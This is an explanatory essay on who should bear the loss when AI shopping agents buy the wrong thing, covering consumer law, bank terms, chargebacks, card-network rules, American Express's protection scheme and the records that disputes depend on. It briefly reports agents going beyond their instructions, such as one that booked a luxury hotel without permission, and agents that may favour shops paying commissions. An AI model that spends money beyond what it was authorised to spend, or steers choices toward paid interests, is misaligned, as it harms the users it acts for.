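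Businesses get similar terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm contrasts this with a Senate bill, announced in October, that would make developers and operators liable for what their agents do. The bill is about agents that hack into computers, so it wouldn't help a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong product.

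Some consumer laws override terms that put this loss on the user. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't exclude that duty in a consumer contract. But a careful service can still make mistakes, so the user would have to show that the wrong purchase resulted from carelessness.

### The user chose the agent

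The case for leaving the loss with the user is that the user chose to use an agent, chose which one, wrote the instruction and saves time by delegating. The user could also have ruled out non-returnable goods. If someone else always bore the loss, users would have less reason to give careful instructions and could blame the agent whenever they changed their minds.

Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, thinks the customer could be responsible for the loss if they failed to specify safeguards or intent (Lukka 2026, *BFSI Summit*). If the customer gave clear consent and the agent went outside it, he thinks the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay.

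American banks also tend to put the risk on users. Several have warned that customers may have to pay the charges when an AI they authorised misunderstands an instruction, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. From 1 January 2027, giving an AI agent access to JPMorgan Chase's digital services will count as authorising everything the agent does there, the National Law Review reports.

But users have little control over how well an agent understands what they want. Someone who hires an assistant can interview them, watch them work and claim against them for carelessness. The user of an AI agent can only switch products, and two models from the same company can behave very differently when a dishonest seller asks for a second payment. Even people in the industry have this problem. Newcomer reports that Ilan Zerbib, the founder of the startup Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a nice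 hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without permission.

Kamdar's test also depends on how much detail counts as clear. Any instruction that leaves the agent something to decide is vague in some respect. If users bore the loss from every gap in their instructions, the company behind the agent would pay only when the agent broke an explicit limit, and payment software can already block most of those purchases.

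### The platform may be able to prevent the mistake most cheaply

Economists who study accident law often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. Wagman suggests this test for AI agents and wants the industry to settle in advance who bears the loss. The New York enforcement attorney whose remarks PYMNTS reported in November similarly concluded that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule covers the blender, but it covers the ink only if the instructions include what the user obviously meant as well as what the user said.

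To illustrate the test, suppose agents place 1,000 orders, each for $75 of non-returnable ink, and 20 of the orders are useless to the buyer. The table compares four responses, with users' time valued at $20 an hour. The figures for approval prompts come from the most helpful prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which took 33 seconds and caught 76% of bad requests. The other figures are assumptions.

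| Who acts | What they do | Cost of doing it | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Platform | Checks each order against what it knows about the household, for 5 cents, and catches half the mistakes | $50 | $750 | $800 |
| User | Reads a helpful prompt before every order | $183 | $360 | $543 |
| Shop | Takes back the 20 unopened orders, at $10 each | $200 | $0 | $200 |

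The platform isn't the cheapest on these figures, but its total would also fall to $200 if its check caught 90% of the mistakes, and only the platform can improve that check. The platform also designs the prompt. With the ordinary prompt from the same experiment, which took 16 seconds and caught 45% of the mistakes, the user's total would be about $914. The argument for placing the loss on the platform is therefore mainly that it controls most of the fixes and has the data to compare them, even if its own fix isn't always the cheapest. A user who reads every prompt also loses much of the convenience of having an agent.

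Platforms could probably afford to pay for mistakes. For the household that makes ten $30 purchases a month, mostly returnable, the expected loss was $5 a month if the agent got 5% of them wrong, and it would be $1 if the agent got 1% wrong. A platform could add that to a subscription and compete on the size of the charge. Wagman argues more generally that companies can price and insure a risk once somebody clearly bears it.

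If platforms bore the loss, they would make agents more cautious. Agents might ask users about every purchase or avoid small shops with unfamiliar return policies. Some users would claim refunds for purchases they had changed their minds about. An agent that users run on their own computers may also have no platform to cover the loss.

Existing law gives users only partial help against a platform. At the same November conference, a senior New York enforcement attorney warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully shield its makers if it mishandles users' funds, and mentioned product liability as a possible claim (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). But product liability is a poor fit for wasted money, because most American states don't allow such claims for purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software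 but doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

Regulators may find it easier to use laws against deceptive business practices. In July 2026, a New York court let the state's attorney general proceed with a lawsuit against the operator of a payment network that allegedly launched without adequate safeguards while advertising itself as "safe" and "secure" (The National Law Review, *New York Court Allows Peer-to-Peer Payment Fraud Lawsuit to Proceed*). The case is about scams, and the court hasn't decided whether the operator broke the law, but a platform that promises an agent will shop "just like you" might face a similar argument. New York's banking regulator opened an inquiry into agents in consumer finance on 3 December and signalled that it may seek new safeguards (Hill 2026, *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*).

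### The shop can resell the ink

The shop has the lowest total in the table because the ink is still worth $75 to somebody with the right printer, and the shop is better at finding that person than the user is. This is a good argument for making shops accept returns, as European law generally does for online purchases. The argument doesn't work for a flight on the wrong weekend, which the airline may be unable to resell.

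A chargeback is a much cruder way to make the shop bear the loss, since the shop loses the money unless it can prove that the payment was properly authorised. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* asks how a shop can prove this when the cardholder never took part in the purchase. A shop that fails to prove it loses the $75, and the ink too if the user keeps it. Under card network rules the shop should win the dispute over purchase C because the user authorised the agent, but it may not have a record that shows this.

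Shops object that they would be paying for somebody else's misunderstanding, since they couldn't see the user's instruction and sold what the agent asked for. Shops with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor, Goodwin notes. Large retailers can make agent platforms take the risk by contract, but a small shop rarely has the bargaining power. Its simplest defence is to block agents, which hurts users whose agents work well.

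### Banks could share the loss, as they do for scams

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer. The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000 per claim and recovers half from the bank that received the money. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud through AI agents the same way. The law firm warns that banks' total exposure could be large, because agents can make many payments quickly, and advises banks to sign risk-sharing contracts with agent developers.

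The main advantage for consumers is that they would have one place to complain and wouldn't need to know whether the model, the shop or the network caused the problem. The bank would refund the money and then argue with the other companies, and it already has staff who handle disputes.

But the scheme's reasoning assumes a fraudster. The receiving bank pays half because it gave a criminal an account and might have noticed suspicious transfers. In purchase C, the receiving bank's customer is an honest shop selling ink, and neither bank could have noticed anything wrong. Making the banks pay would insure the user but wouldn't improve the agent, unless the banks could pass the cost on to the platform. When the British scheme began, it also let banks deduct up to £100 from each claim, enough to wipe out a claim for the ink.

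### Why the chip-card rule is hard to copy

In October 2015, the card networks changed who bore the loss from counterfeit cards at most American shops. If a criminal copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the shop's side bore the loss. The issuer bore it if the card had no chip or if both sides had adopted the technology. Wagman cites the rule as a model for AI agents.

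The chip-card rule worked well partly because it depended on whether the terminal could read a chip, a simple fact that the payment data showed. Chips also prevented the fraud at issue because criminals couldn't easily copy them. A similar rule for signed mandates, sketched in the table, could assign some losses just as clearly.

| What happened | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The platform sent no signed mandate | Platform |
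| The shop accepted an order that broke a limit it could read | Shop |
| The issuer approved a payment above a limit it held | Issuer |
| Everyone followed the mandate, and the user changed their mind | User |
| Everyone followed the mandate, and the agent misunderstood the user | Not determined by who adopted the technology |

The ink purchase belongs in the last row because the platform, the shop and the issuer can all have the newest systems and follow every rule, and the user still ends up with useless cartridges. Under the chip rule, the issuer paid by default for losses that remained after everyone had upgraded. A rule for agents needs a default too, and choosing it means deciding who should pay for a misreading.

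A misreading can also have several causes. The user may have left an old printer on an account, the shop's page may have described the cartridge as fitting "most models", and the agent may have guessed instead of asking. A court could divide the $75 loss among the parties, but a payment network processing millions of disputes needs a rule that its staff can apply in minutes.

### American Express has offered to pay for some mistakes

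American Express, which both issues cards and runs its own network, promises in *The next generation of commerce* that it will "in the future" protect eligible U.S. cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the instruction that the cardholder approved. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, if possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

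ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes how American Express's system links a purchase to the customer's instruction. The agent's software records the instruction and its limits, such as the shop and the maximum budget, and the cardholder approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a token as proof of that approval. The agent exchanges the token for a substitute card number, and the system uses both records to check that the final purchase matches the instruction. In October the system had no live integrations.

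An issuer might volunteer to bear this loss because it earns money on every purchase. Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, told Fortune that agents will make fewer mistakes over time and that confident customers will bring more transactions to the network (Kubinec 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). He also said the company already has processes for handling disputes. An ordinary bank that issues cards on another company's network would have less to gain.

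The promise would cover the blender if the user had approved the $80 limit in American Express's system. It probably wouldn't cover the ink, because an eligible error is a purchase that deviates from the approved instruction, and nothing the household wrote down ruled out that ink. American Express also says it may reject claims where the instruction is subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice", and "keep the household stocked" isn't much more precise. A claim would be strong if the user had written "ink only for the printer model I have listed", but a user who had foreseen the problem would have little need for the protection.

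The exclusion is understandable, since no claims handler can decide whether a hotel was "really nice". But it means the best protection currently available works better for mistakes that software can detect than for mistakes of judgement.

### Who has the evidence?

Tricia Wagner and Amy Mushahwar, who advise companies on payment security, describe on Mondaq a consumer who asks an AI assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. They write that records will probably exist in such a dispute, but it is unclear whether anyone can authenticate them, link them to the purchase and produce them when needed. In the ink purchase, the records are spread across three companies.

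| Record | Who holds it | What it could show about the ink |
|---|---|---|
| The user's conversation with the agent | Platform, and the user if they saved it | Whether the user ever mentioned a printer |
| What the agent read before choosing | Platform | Where the model number came from |
| Product page and order | Shop | Whether the page wrongly described the cartridge |
| Amount, shop and time | Issuer | That the payment kept within the limits |

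The platform holds the most important records but needs them least. A user who sues the platform normally has to prove the claim, and a shop fighting a chargeback has to prove that the user authorised the purchase, so a missing log weakens both their cases. If the platform deletes its logs after 30 days, it may well avoid paying either of them.

The missing log matters even more when the parties disagree about what happened. Wagner and Mushahwar point out that an agent that misread its instructions, an agent taken over by a criminal, and a criminal's program posing as the user's agent can look the same early in a dispute. The issuer will usually have to refund the user if an impostor bought the ink, but the user probably pays if their own agent bought it by mistake. Without a log, a user whose agent misread an instruction can report an impostor, honestly or not.

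Network rules are beginning to help. According to Goodwin, Visa requires platforms to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep the records. A platform that complies probably avoids Visa's fines, but the user can still bring a claim against it. Users can also protect themselves by saving their instructions, limits and approvals, as ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises. European and British users can demand a copy of their personal data, which should include the conversation, and the platform must normally provide it within a month.

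A better rule would put the burden on whoever controls the record of the agent's decisions. If a user shows that a purchase was useless and the platform can't produce the record of why its agent chose it, the platform should bear the loss. This would demand little of a careful platform. It would also be easier to apply than a test of whether the agent was reasonable, because an arbiter can see at once whether the record exists.

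### When shops pay the platform

If the ink shop pays the platform a commission, the user has to wonder whether the agent's mistake was an honest one. It can be hard to tell, as with Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025 and that charged shops a small fee on each sale. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, the fee did not influence product results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether a shop had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A faster checkout is convenient for the buyer, so the ranking may have been fair, but it also favoured shops that paid. OpenAI has since shelved the feature, and it took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, Wagman notes.

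Wagman wants platforms to owe users a duty of loyalty, with enforceable standards on whose interests the agent serves and how the platform discloses paid influence. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, whose article *The End of Shopping* is forthcoming, worry about the same conflict of interest. The National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, which introduces a podcast interview with Bartholomew, lists protection against self-dealing, independent audits and "algorithmic nutrition labels" among the safeguards he discusses.

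A duty of loyalty would not shift the loss for most bad purchases, because most have nothing to do with commissions. Even where the platform was disloyal, the usual remedy could be too small. An agent who takes a secret commission normally has to hand it over, but a 5 per cent commission on the ink is only $3.75, and the user has lost $75. Few users would discover the commission anyway. A loyalty law would protect users better if it made the platform refund the whole purchase unless it could show that the payment played no part in the choice.

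Auditors could use the method Buecheler and colleagues applied to best-seller claims to test whether commissions sway an agent's choices. They would raise the price at a shop that pays the platform a commission until the agent chooses that shop only half the time. If the agent is as likely to choose $110 headphones from that shop as the same pair for $100 from a shop that pays no commission, the commission is costing the user up to $10 a pair.
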